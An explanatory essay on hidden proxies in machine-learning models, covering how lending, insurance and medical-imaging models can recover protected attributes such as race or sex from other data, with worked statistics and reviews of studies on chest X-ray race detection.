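# Hidden proxies in large AI models: why links a model finds between kinds of data are hard to identify and audit

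## What a proxy is and what makes one hidden

A proxy is a piece of data that stands in for something else. In machine learning, the term comes up mostly in debates about discrimination. A bank's model may never receive an applicant's race, but it does receive the applicant's postcode, which in a segregated city carries much of the same information. Lenders and regulators have long known about such obvious proxies. Machine-learning models can also find links between kinds of data that no person chose, expected or can perceive, and these are much harder to deal with. Checking a model for them involves three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the model can recover the protected information, whether its decisions depend on that information, and whether a person could tell.

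A lender can use a machine-learning program to search its records of past loans for patterns that separate borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. The result is a model, which takes facts about a new applicant (the inputs) and predicts an outcome (the target), in this case default. A protected attribute is a trait that the lender's decision should not depend on. For American consumer credit, these traits are set by statute. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) lists them as race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, receipt of public assistance, and good-faith use of one's consumer-credit rights. A proxy is an input or a combination of inputs that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it.

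People used neighbourhoods this way before they had computers to do it. In redlining, financial firms refused to serve areas where mostly African Americans lived. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, treat redlining as the standard case of deliberate proxy discrimination. Proxy discrimination can also be unintentional. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes a bank whose system predicts default from postcode. If the postcodes it rates as high-risk are also where a minority lives, the bank treats that minority worse.

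An input can be a proxy even if it describes something other than the applicant. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest settled with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, which alleged that Earnest's lending model had used the average default rate at a given college. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG Reaches Settlement with Student Loan Company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025) quotes the office's claim that the variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Because the case settled, the claim remains an allegation, but it is easy to see how this could happen, since colleges differ in who attends them and a college's default rate partly reflects its students.

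### Why deleting the attribute does not remove it

The simplest safeguard is to leave the protected attribute out of the data. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, or blindness. Few of them think it is enough, because other inputs still encode the same information, a problem usually called redundant encoding. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) gives hair length and names as close proxies for gender or race. Sharma (2026), an employee of the online lender Upstart, adds ZIP codes, surnames and occupations in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*.

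A simple proxy is a single input that reveals the attribute. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear example in the Adult dataset, a set of records on 48,842 people from the 1994 US census that researchers often use for practice. One column gives each person's relationship to the householder. Of the 19,716 people listed as "husband", one is female, and of the 2,331 listed as "wife", three are male. Even with the sex column deleted, these two entries reveal the sex of nearly half the people in the dataset almost without error. A proxy can work much better for some people than for others. The column is far less informative about people listed as "not in family", of whom 6,713 are men and 5,870 are women.

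A complex proxy is a set of inputs that reveals the attribute only in combination. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that began to admit girls in a particular year. Attendance and age are each weak evidence of sex, but together they can show that someone is male, because everyone who attended and is above a certain age is male. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, points out that the language someone speaks at home is much stronger evidence of being an immigrant when the country they live in is also known. For example, speaking Polish at home is stronger evidence of being an immigrant in Chicago than in Kraków.

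In the extreme case, inputs reveal the protected attribute only in combination. Suppose the protected attribute *T* is either 0 or 1, and let *X* be a fair coin toss, also recorded as 0 or 1. Let *P* equal *T* when *X* is 0 and the opposite of *T* when *X* is 1. Neither *P* nor *X* alone gives any information about *T*, but together they determine it exactly, so an auditor who checked the inputs one at a time would pass both.

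Deleting the proxies too is usually unworkable, according to *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, Hilde Weerts's online course book, partly because nobody can always anticipate which patterns a model will use to approximate the attribute. Deleting them also reduces accuracy. Sharma gives the example of the length of an applicant's credit history, which is useful for judging a loan but could also be a proxy for age. Prince and Schwarcz argue that banning the obvious proxies does little except push a model toward less intuitive ones, which are harder to audit by eye.

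### Capacity and use

So far we have discussed whether the information is present. Weerts and colleagues, building on Tschantz, distinguish this from whether a model acts on it, and give each a name.

Proxy capacity is how well one can recover the protected attribute from an input or a set of inputs. A common measure of it is AUC ("area under the curve"). Suppose a classifier, which is a program that sorts cases into groups, scores people by how likely each is to be a woman. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen woman scores higher than a randomly chosen man. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1.0 is perfect, and 0.9 means the classifier ranks nine out of ten such pairs correctly.

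An input's capacity to serve as a proxy also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a possible proxy that is uncorrelated with the protected attribute worldwide, strongly correlated with it in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. An employer in Atlanta who relied on a worldwide audit would miss the local correlation.

Proxy use means that the model's decision actually depends on the information about the attribute that the proxy carries. Capacity does not guarantee use. Weerts and colleagues note that modern software could probably predict skin colour from a photograph of a face, but it does not follow that every face-recognition system uses that information to anyone's disadvantage. They explain that a model might not use a proxy because it does not help to predict the target, or because other inputs predict the target better, in which case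 a training method that penalizes complexity will tend to drop the proxy. Tschantz illustrates the difference between capacity and use with two sentences, "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending", which is about the data, and "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race", which is about the model.

It is also hard to tell whether a model uses an input as a proxy. The natural test is to change the input and see whether the prediction changes, but the prediction may change with the postcode for a reason other than race. A home insurer might charge more in one postcode because the river floods there. Tschantz adds that some learning methods give a little weight to any input with even a small association with the target, so auditors learn little from finding that a model uses an input unless they also know how large the effect is and why it occurs.

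### Disagreement over the word

Researchers do not agree on what a proxy is. Tschantz surveyed the definitions in earlier work and found that some are based on statistical association, others on cause and effect, and others on intention.

The loosest definition counts any input that correlates with a protected attribute as a proxy. Almost everything qualifies, including cases where the label seems wrong. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is hardly using it as a stand-in for race. Anupam Datta and colleagues require the proxy and the attribute to predict each other. By that definition, the locker room someone uses at a gym is a proxy for sex, but their individual locker is not, because knowing a person's sex does not tell you which of many lockers they have. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues reserve the word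 for things the attribute may have caused, which would exclude pairs that are linked only by a common cause. Tschantz's counterexample is an employer who wants to avoid workers with high medical costs and so asks who is willing to gather shopping carts. Good health makes people both more willing to gather carts and less likely to have high medical costs, but neither of these causes the other.

For Prince and Schwarcz, whether an input is a proxy depends on why it is useful. Suppose a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are relatively likely to have a family history of those cancers. If the insurer added applicants' genetic risk to the model, membership would probably no longer help predict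 claims, whereas adding their race would leave membership as predictive as before. Prince and Schwarcz therefore count membership as a proxy for genetic risk and not for race, even though African Americans pay the higher prices. The correlation-only definition would count it as a proxy for both.

The definition of a proxy is still disputed. Sharma objects to a definition from the US Federal Reserve, under which an input is a proxy only if it predicts the target solely through its association with the protected group. That definition depends on the prediction task, so the same input could be a proxy in one model but not in another. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines a proxy relative to a stated body of background knowledge, and proves that there is no proxy if the protected attribute does not appear in that knowledge. This may be workable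 for a lawyer arguing about a known link, but it is poorly suited to links nobody has noticed.

Tschantz concludes that no single definition is correct and that the term covers a cluster of related concerns. The broad definition is probably the safer starting point for an auditor who does not yet know what to look for, because it rules nothing out in advance. It flags far too much, but the auditor can then narrow the list by asking whether the model uses each candidate and why.

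### Four ways a link stays hidden

A hidden proxy is one that the people responsible for a model did not anticipate and cannot readily perceive, name or explain. Whether a proxy is hidden therefore depends on who those people are and what tools they have. A proxy can be hidden from them in at least four ways.

People may be unable to perceive the cue. A sniffer dog at an airport can pick out one suitcase from a row that looks and smells the same to its handler, even if the handler has twenty years of experience. Similarly, software that reads images or sound works on exact numerical values, so it can detect differences too faint or too scattered for a person to see or hear. More expertise does not necessarily help people perceive them.

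Or the cue may consist of many weak signals, each of them trivial. Think of a year of supermarket receipts. Hardly any single purchase settles whether the shopper is a man or a woman, yet the whole pile might. The arithmetic is simple in an idealized case. Suppose each of *n* shopping habits follows a bell curve in both groups, the two averages differ by *d* standard deviations, and within each group the habits are unrelated to one another. The best classifier that uses all of them has

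AUC = Φ(*d*√*n* / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *d* at 0.2, a small difference, one habit gives an AUC of about 0.56, barely better than guessing. Twenty-five give 0.76 and a hundred give 0.92. Real habits overlap, so real gains come more slowly, but someone who inspected each habit and found only a faint correlation would have badly underestimated the set.

The remaining two are easy to confuse, and Selbst and Barocas were the ones who separated them. They call a model inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". A model can be inscrutable even when its full rules are disclosed. Their test is whether a person could run the model in their head. They quote an old credit-scoring system that gave applicants 39 points for having lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points for between six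 months and a year and five months, and 27 points for between a year and a half and three years and five months. Applicants could not get back to 39 until they had stayed seven and a half years. Time at an address is only one input, and nobody could keep track of dozens like it if each altered the effect of the others.

A neural network is a series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using adjustable settings called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights over many examples so that the final output is right more often. The list of numbers that represents an input at one layer is called an activation. Engineers do not decide what these numbers should mean. An activation may contain a protected attribute in a form that a classifier can detect but people cannot recognize, and the network's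 decision may or may not depend on it. In 2018, Selbst and Barocas treated features without human meaning as a lesser concern because models for credit and similar decisions mostly used inputs that experts had designed by hand. That reasoning does not apply to a network that builds its own features from images or text.

A model can also be easy to read but hard to make sense of. Selbst and Barocas call such a model nonintuitive, and borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm in which marketers know which style of shoe to advertise to you from the fruit you usually eat at breakfast. The rule is already simple, so simplifying the model would not help. Without an explanation of why the rule works, nobody can judge whether the fruit is a proxy for age, income, religion or nothing in particular. Prince and Schwarcz apply the point to their insurer, whose staff might know exactly which web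 page raises a customer's premium without realizing that it does so because it reveals genetic risk.

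## How a model rebuilds information it was denied

In Prince and Schwarcz's example, a life insurer's model learns in training to raise premiums for customers who join a Facebook group about BRCA testing. Nobody at the insurer chose that rule. Without data on Facebook groups, the model might have learned to use another sign of a family history of cancer.

### How training finds a stand-in

A life insurer trains its model on what it knows about past customers and the claims that followed. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to shrink the gap between predicted and actual claims. An input gains influence if it reduces this error, and nothing in the procedure checks why it does. In traditional statistics, as Prince and Schwarcz point out, an analyst starts with a hypothesis about which facts should matter, and so has at least thought about each input. A learning program instead tries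 combinations of everything the firm has collected or bought, which may include search queries, clicks, location records and phone sensor readings.

Suppose the insurer has 1,000 customers, of whom 100 carry a high-risk variant, and that 30% of carriers make a claim, against 10% of everyone else. Fifty customers belong to the Facebook group, and 25 of them are carriers. Membership itself doesn't affect health, but members claim at a rate of 20% and non-members at about 11.6%. A model with no genetic data therefore makes smaller errors if it charges members more, using membership as a proxy for the variant. Once the insurer adds the variant to the data, membership no longer improves the model's predictions, because carriers claim at 30% and non-carriers at 10% whether or not they belong to the group. This is why Prince and Schwarcz's test for a proxy is to control for the attribute and see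 whether the input still predicts anything.

Statisticians know the effect as omitted-variable bias. Let *Y* be the outcome, *X* the input and *A* the attribute, and suppose that

*Y* = *βX* + *γA* + noise.

An analyst who fits *Y* to *X* without *A* will get, on average, a coefficient of *β* + *γδ*, where *δ* is the share of people with the attribute among those who have the input, minus the share among those who don't. In the example, *β* is zero, *γ* is 0.20 (the gap between 30% and 10%), and *δ* is about 0.42, since half the members are carriers but only about 8% of non-members are. The coefficient is therefore about 0.084, which is the gap between 20% for members and 11.6% for non-members.

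A model therefore gains from a proxy only if the attribute adds something to the prediction that the other inputs do not (*γ*) and some input reveals the attribute (*δ*). If *γ* is zero, training provides no incentive to build a proxy, however easy the attribute is to infer from the data. If *γ* is large and the most obvious proxy is deleted, the model can still use the next-best one. Prince and Schwarcz expect a model without genetic test results or family history to rely on television viewing, spending and location instead.

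Insurers can run a version of the control test today. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes fitting prices with and without the protected attribute and checking whether the coefficient on a suspect input shifts. The alternative, training a classifier to predict the attribute from the other inputs, supports only the weaker conclusion that those inputs could serve as a proxy. The classifier measures something like *δ* but not *γ*. The stronger test requires knowing customers' protected attributes and having a model with a coefficient to check. A neural network may have millions of weights, with no single weight for Facebook membership.

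A suspected proxy can also turn out not to be one. Car and home insurers in the United States routinely use credit information to set premiums, and critics say it stands in for race or income. Prince and Schwarcz think the practice almost certainly hurts low-income and minority customers more than others, and they find the criticism plausible on its face. But they say much of the available evidence suggests that credit information predicts claims because it measures how careful people are. If so, it would still predict claims after an insurer controlled for race and income, and something other than proxying would explain the unequal prices.

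### Why the attribute predicts the target

The example relied on the assumption that genetic risk predicts claims. Prince and Schwarcz divide proxy discrimination into three types, according to why the forbidden attribute is predictive.

In the causal type, the attribute itself causes the outcome. Their example is Huntington's disease. People with more than a certain number of repeats in the HTT gene essentially always develop it, people below the threshold never do, and no other fact about them improves the prediction. An insurer that is barred from using the genetic test can still gain from any data that helps predict the result, such as family history (the child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the disease) or visits to a support group's website.

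In the opaque type, the attribute predicts the outcome for a reason that nobody can yet put into the data. Young women tend to drive more safely than young men, so sex predicts car-insurance claims. The underlying factor is how carefully someone drives, which is hard to measure. If an insurer drops sex from its data without measuring care, its model can still predict claims better by using anything that reveals sex. Sometimes nobody knows the reason. A genetic variant may mark people at higher risk only because it tends to accompany another stretch of DNA that no one has identified.

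The indirect type arises when the true cause is measurable but missing from the data. For example, an employer may be hiring for a job that tall people do better, but have no record of applicants' height. Sex predicts height, but the law forbids using sex, so the model estimates height from Netflix viewing habits, which predict sex. Adding sex to the data would make the viewing habits redundant, and adding height would make sex redundant too. With Huntington's disease, there is no further variable to add that would make the forbidden information redundant.

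Prince and Schwarcz therefore make two predictions about what will happen as firms gather more data. When an attribute is directly predictive, as it is for causal and opaque proxies, models will get better at finding proxies for it, and bans on the obvious proxies will push them toward less intuitive ones. But indirect proxies may well become rarer, because a larger dataset is more likely to include the true cause. Some opaque proxies could disappear in the same way. Car insurers increasingly use telematics, devices that record things such as how often a driver stops suddenly, and the driver's sex adds less to a model's predictions when the model has good data on driving. If telematics data exist but an insurer leaves them out of its model, the model will still use a proxy for sex, and that proxy will now be indirect instead of opaque.

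These categories usually overlap. Women live longer than men partly for biological reasons, partly because of measurable habits such as smoking, and perhaps partly because of social roles that no dataset records. A life insurer's proxy for sex would therefore belong to all three categories, and adding data on smoking would weaken the proxy without removing it.

Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination "virtually inevitable" when the forbidden attribute is directly predictive. That seems too strong for small datasets. Huntington's disease is so rare that an insurer's few thousand records might not include a single carrier, and training cannot find a proxy for an attribute that never affects the model's errors. They argue that training pushes a model toward proxies, but how closely those proxies match the attribute depends on the data. Measurements are needed to tell whether their predictions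 hold for larger models.

### How weak cues add up

The less intuitive proxies can also be combinations of inputs, rather than single inputs like a Facebook group. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argued in a 2014 essay, *How big data is unfair*, that sufficiently rich sets of inputs typically encode race and gender redundantly. A small calculation shows why this is plausible even if no single input is strongly correlated with either.

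Suppose two groups of people differ on a list of yes/no cues, such as whether someone owns a bicycle. Each cue is present in 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and within each group the cues are independent. We pick one person at random from each group and use a single cue to guess which of the two is from A. The person from A has the cue and the person from B lacks it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. They match with probability 0.48, in which case we guess at random and are right half the time. The AUC, which is the probability of guessing correctly, is therefore 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60.

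With twenty cues, the best method is to count how many each person has. Members of A average 12 and members of B average 8, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 in each group. If we pick one person at random from each group, the difference between their counts averages 4, with a standard deviation of about 3.1, and the person from A has the higher count about 90% of the time. With a hundred cues, the difference averages 20 with a standard deviation of only 6.9, which gives an AUC of about 0.998. The average difference grows in proportion to the number of cues, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. The AUC rises faster here than in the earlier shopping example because each cue separates the groups by about 0.4 standard deviations instead of 0.2.

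If the groups are the same size, a person's odds of belonging to A start out even. Each cue they have multiplies those odds by 1.5, and each cue they lack divides them by 1.5. Someone with 12 of the 20 cues has four more present than absent, so their odds are about 5 to 1. With 16 cues the odds are about 130 to 1, and with 10 they are still even. So even with an AUC of 0.90, many people's group remains uncertain. Counting cues would put about 81% of people in the right group.

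Real cues overlap. Someone who buys nappies probably also buys baby food, so the second purchase adds little to the first. If every pair of cues has a correlation of *ρ* within each group, then *n* cues are worth only about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* at just 0.1, twenty cues are worth about seven and a hundred about nine. No number of them is worth more than ten.

| Number of cues | AUC if cues are unrelated | AUC if every pair has a correlation of 0.1 |
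|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.81 |

More data of the same kind therefore brings diminishing returns. A new kind of data, with errors largely unrelated to those in the old, may help a model much more than another hundred columns of shopping data. Correlation between inputs can also help. In the coin-toss example, neither *P* nor *X* alone gave any information about *T*, but together they determined it, because the relationship between them differed between the two groups. Simple counting would miss that difference, but a model that can combine inputs in more complicated ways could find it.

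The calculation so far shows how well a classifier could tell A from B if it were trained to do so. A lender's model is trained to predict default and isn't given the group labels, but we can still work out how much the cues would help it. Suppose that the groups are equal in size and differ in their default rates, and that the cues predict default only by revealing the group. One cue would then provide 4% of the reduction in average squared error that the model would get from knowing the group, twenty unrelated cues about half, and a hundred more than 90%. With enough cues, then, leaving group membership out of the data reduces the model's accuracy very little. This assumes that the lender has enough past loans for the model to learn the right weights. With few records, noise can hide the benefit of each weak cue.

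Actual credit data can fall far short of the ideal case. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) trained classifiers to recover customers' gender from 30,000 records from Taiwan, which cover credit limits, bills, payments and repayment history, along with age, education and marital status. They tested two kinds of model, three ways of balancing the data, and inputs with and without the demographic columns. The classifiers did better when they had age and marital status, but the best AUC was 0.65, which two of the idealized cues would match. One likely reason for the low score is that successive monthly bills on the same card mostly repeat each other.

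Navya and colleagues conclude that the credit models discriminate through these proxies, but their recovery experiment shows only that a classifier trained to find gender can find some of it. The models that predict default were separate from that classifier, and they passed all three standard fairness checks that the study applied. The study also found that age influenced the predictions differently for women and men. This hints that age stands in for gender, but age could matter to repayment for other reasons.

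### What the lending studies found

Insurance papers often state as fact that models rebuild information they were denied. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025), for instance, describes machine-learning models as effectively reconstructing the forbidden attribute from neutral features. The evidence from lending is more mixed, mainly because unequal predictions can arise without any reconstruction.

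*Big Data and Discrimination* (2019) tested what happens when a lender withholds race from its model. Gillis and Spiess used records of mortgage applications made in the Boston area in 1990, and simulated the defaults because the records don't show who later defaulted. They trained a random forest, which combines the answers of many branching sets of yes/no questions, on 2,000 clients with about fifty variables each, then applied it to 2,000 new clients. Predicted default rates differed between White, Black and Hispanic applicants. Much of the difference remained when they removed race from the inputs. Also removing the ten variables most correlated with race reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

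The disparity that remained after race was removed is better explained by ordinary differences between the groups than by the model rebuilding race from the other variables. Gillis and Spiess had built their simulation so that race had no direct effect on default. Applicants of different races defaulted at different rates only because they differed in other respects, such as income. When the model had all of those other variables, *γ* was zero and race added no predictive information. Removing ten more variables might have made a proxy for race useful, since the model then lacked relevant information, but the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of ordinary group differences.

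Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Predictably Unequal?*, using data on real American mortgages. They compared traditional models of default with machine-learning ones and distinguished two ways a better model could change what each borrower pays. One is flexibility. A traditional model might add a fixed penalty for high debt, while a flexible one can learn that debt matters more for people with low incomes. If high debt and low income occur together more often in one group, that group's predicted risk rises even if the model has no information about group membership. The other is triangulation, their term for working out an excluded characteristic from the remaining inputs.

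They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning. In their model of the credit market, the switch also widened the differences in interest rates between groups. Most of that widening came from flexibility, and a smaller part came from triangulation. The study is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that a more powerful credit model does better mainly by guessing people's race. It does not show that triangulation matters little in other settings. Mortgage lenders already hold detailed financial records, so knowing race may add little to their predictions. A life insurer that knows nothing about its customers' genes could gain much more from inferring them.

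In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues experimented on seven datasets, five of them tables of personal records and two of them collections of medical images. They made proxies stronger by adding a column that contained the protected attribute plus random noise, and weaker by deleting the columns that best predicted that attribute. They also introduced label bias, meaning errors in the recorded outcomes that hurt one group, by changing some of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes to bad ones. In other runs they removed members of that group from the training data. They always tested the models on unaltered records.

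Missing group members did less harm than researchers usually assume, but proxies combined with label bias could do far more. The formula for omitted-variable bias suggests why. Falsifying one group's outcomes makes membership of that group predict the recorded target, which raises *γ*, and adding a proxy raises *δ*. Without a proxy, a model could not distinguish the people whose outcomes were falsified, and would spread the error over everyone. Ceccon and colleagues created these biases artificially, so their results do not show how often such harm occurs in practice. They do suggest that the danger is greatest where past decisions were unfair, because a model then reduces its error by reproducing the unfairness.

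Even when a model relies on a proxy, an auditor may no longer find that proxy after the model is refitted to a new sample. In a second experiment, Gillis and Spiess used the lasso, a method that penalizes the weight a model places on each input, so that most inputs end up with a weight of exactly zero. This leaves a short list of variables that looks easy to inspect. They drew ten samples from the same simulated population and fitted the lasso to each, with more than eighty yes/no variables to choose from. A few variables appeared consistently, but the rest of the list changed from sample to sample with little discernible pattern. The resulting predictions were still distributed across racial groups in much the same way. Gillis and Spiess compared the general shape of the predictions, not their accuracy, and they note that some individuals would get different results from different versions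 of the model.

The instability arises because, when two inputs carry nearly the same information, the lasso reduces its penalty by keeping only one, and which one it keeps depends on chance variation in the sample. Spiess and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan had already called the problem "ubiquitous in machine learning" in a 2017 article. A lender that refits its model every few months could therefore unintentionally replace a variable that an auditor had objected to with another that carries nearly the same information.

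## Medical images: a link that experts cannot see

The lending studies used tables with named columns, so an auditor could at least examine each one. A neural network receives a chest X-ray as a grid of brightness values, usually more than 50,000, and no single value means anything by itself.

The most closely studied hidden proxy in these images is the patient's self-identified race. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) reported in *Reading Race* that ordinary neural networks can tell from a chest X-ray whether a patient identifies as Asian, Black or White. Largely the same team published a revised version in a medical journal as *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022).

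Radiologists know of no visible sign of race on an X-ray, and many had assumed that race has nothing to do with reading one. Neither paper tested radiologists on the same task, so the claim that they can't identify race from an X-ray rests on professional experience. The result is also odd because both papers define race as the group patients say they belong to, which is a social category, while an X-ray records how much radiation passes through tissue.

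### How well the networks did

The team used three large chest X-ray collections: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and a private one from Emory University in Atlanta. In the 2022 version, these cover about 209,000 patients. The researchers took standard networks already trained on everyday photographs, trained them further on X-rays labelled with race, and tested them on patients left out of the training. In the preprint, the AUC for telling Black patients from everyone else ranged from 0.95 to 0.99, depending on the hospital and the type of network.

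A network that does this well may have learned something specific to one hospital. For example, if a clinic with mostly Black patients had an old scanner, the network could score well by recognizing the scanner. To test for this, Gichoya and colleagues trained a network at each of the three institutions and tested it at the other two. The AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.91 and 0.98 across the three racial groups. The main explanation therefore can't be a quirk of a single institution, but it could still be practices that American hospitals share.

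The same approach worked on other images. Chest CT scans gave an AUC of 0.96, which dropped to 0.87 and 0.90 on scans from elsewhere. X-rays of the neck and hand gave about 0.9, and mammograms 0.81. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reached only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that its training method was the cause, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the images.

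### Explanations that fell short

The racial groups may differ in an ordinary medical trait that shows on an X-ray. The team tested several such traits by training simple classifiers to predict race from patients' recorded details, without the images.

| What the classifier received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels, Boston | 0.61 |
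| Disease labels, Stanford | 0.57 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |
| The mammogram itself | 0.81 |
| The chest X-ray itself | 0.94–0.99 |

Other checks gave similar results. The image networks still reached AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 when the researchers compared only patients with a similar body-mass index. On X-rays in which doctors had found nothing wrong, the AUCs were 0.91 to 0.95, about the same as for all the X-rays. The team also capped the brightness of the lightest pixels to hide differences in bone density, though some bone may have remained visible. The networks still scored 0.96 on X-rays from Boston and about 0.94 on those from Stanford.

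One result fits less well, because a network trained on data in which diseases were equally common across the groups reached only 0.75. This figure appears in the 2022 article, but without discussion in the main text. Equalizing disease rates probably meant discarding many images, which would make any network worse, but disease might also contribute more than the labels indicate.

The article's abstract goes further than the evidence when it states that the detection of race is not due to proxies or other characteristics that show up in images. A network could get much more from an image than a classifier can get from body-mass index, which is a single number, or from the disease labels, which are 14 yes/no entries. An X-ray contains a good deal of information about how someone's fat and muscle are distributed, for example. The article's discussion section is more careful and allows that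 a combination of features could be partly responsible.

By the formula for unrelated cues, a classifier would need to combine roughly 270 cues as weak as body-mass index, or 54 as strong as the Boston disease labels, to reach an AUC of 0.98. A patient's chart doesn't contain that many cues, but an image with tens of thousands of pixels might.

### Damaging the images

The researchers next tried to locate the information by destroying parts of the image. One method was to filter the wave patterns that make up any picture, which range from broad ones that carry the overall shapes to very fine ones that carry edges and texture. A low-pass filter keeps the broad patterns, which blurs the picture, while a high-pass filter keeps the fine ones, which leaves something like a faint grey sheet.

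Networks trained on blurred X-rays did well until the blurring was severe. Those trained on just the fine patterns in the images did well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize them as X-rays. Shrinking the images had little effect down to 160 by 160 pixels, where the AUC was still above 0.95, and even images of 4 by 4 pixels gave better results than chance.

The team also cut each X-ray into nine equal rectangles. In the preprint, networks had to distinguish White patients from everyone else, and blacking out any one rectangle left an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91. Using only one rectangle gave an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88 in the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 in the middle row, 0.75 in the bottom corners and 0.60 at the bottom centre. Only the top-row results support Banerjee and colleagues' statement that one ninth of the image is in most cases almost as good as the whole.

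So the information is spread widely and much of it is redundant. But the filtering and cutting experiments can't identify which information the original networks used, because the researchers trained a new network on each kind of damaged image. A new network deprived of one cue can learn another, much as the lasso replaced one credit variable with another between samples. When the team gave damaged images to a network trained on intact ones, the network did considerably worse, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.80 for added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 for blurring.

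### Race in networks trained for other tasks

A network trained to diagnose disease may also learn to detect race. This is more worrying than a network trained specifically to detect race, which would be of little use to a hospital. The preprint describes two tests of this on the Boston images. The researchers trained one network to detect 14 kinds of finding, such as pneumonia, and another to recognize which of 1,509 patients an X-ray belonged to. They then froze each network, removed its final layer and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict race from the remaining activations.

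For Black patients, the probe's AUC was 0.86 on the diagnostic network and 0.83 on the one that recognized patients. For Asian patients, the figures were 0.80 and 0.90. These results do not appear in the main text or tables of the 2022 article.

The preprint points out that if a model used race to misdiagnose every Black patient, a radiologist could not tell from the same images. Diagnostic models are widely used. By May 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 medical devices that use AI, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT.

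The amount of race information in a diagnostic network varies widely between studies. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained the same type of network on the same Boston collection, but their probe reached only 0.64. They included Hispanic patients, used one frontal X-ray per patient, randomly rotated and flipped the training images, and tested on equal numbers of positive cases for each disease and racial group. With so many differences, it is hard to say which mattered, but 0.86 is clearly not a fixed property of diagnostic networks.

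### The search for a cause

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, asked how much a classifier could learn from brightness alone. For each of 298,827 X-rays, they calculated the share of pixels in each shade of grey and discarded the pixels' positions. These shares would be the same if the pixels were shuffled, so they don't show the ribs, lungs or heart. Their best classifier still distinguished Black patients from everyone else with an AUC of 0.77.

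That figure comes from pooling several institutions with different proportions of Black patients. A classifier could therefore predict race partly by recognizing each institution's typical brightness. Within single datasets the classifiers scored lower, at most 0.74 and only about 0.6 on the Boston images. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that brightness counts also retain some information about body build, since larger bodies absorb more radiation.

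The researchers then tested whether the scanner could explain the result. They used X-rays from a single scanner model at Emory and held the tube voltage and exposure roughly constant. Networks trained on the full images scored 0.99 with and without these restrictions. The networks therefore can't have depended on differences in those settings, although such differences may help a network that has access to them.

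Viewing position may also help models detect race. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* explains that the X-ray beam usually passes from back to front in patients who can walk, but often from front to back in those who are immobile or critically ill. The front-to-back view makes the heart look bigger. If one racial group more often has X-rays taken in emergency departments or intensive care, the view becomes a proxy for race. Sutariya and Petersen cite a 2024 study by William Lotter as evidence that technical factors such as viewing position contribute substantially to race detection.

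They probably don't fully explain the result. The Emory experiment used a mobile scanner that staff wheel to the bedside, so most of its X-rays were probably front-to-back views, and the networks still scored 0.99.

A newer approach uses AI to describe the difference in words. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort X-rays by race, with about 75% accuracy across three groups. They collected the images that the network had confidently labelled White or Asian and gave both sets to a system that proposes differences and scores how well each one separates the sets. For the White set, the system listed medical devices, such as ports for delivering drugs into a vein, that ended at a particular point near the heart. For the Asian set, seven of its top ten descriptions were of normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs.

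Shen and colleagues conclude that race prediction depends largely on non-biological factors, but their experiment is weak evidence for that. The system they used can propose only differences that can be put into words, and nobody has been able to name the cue behind race prediction. On a benchmark of known differences, the system's first answer was right 47% of the time, and 23% of the time on the hardest cases. Even when it finds a real difference between two sets of images, the network may have used a different one to sort them.

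The cause may vary with the kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, and that this ability carried over to other institutions. Race predictions were less accurate, carried over poorly, and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

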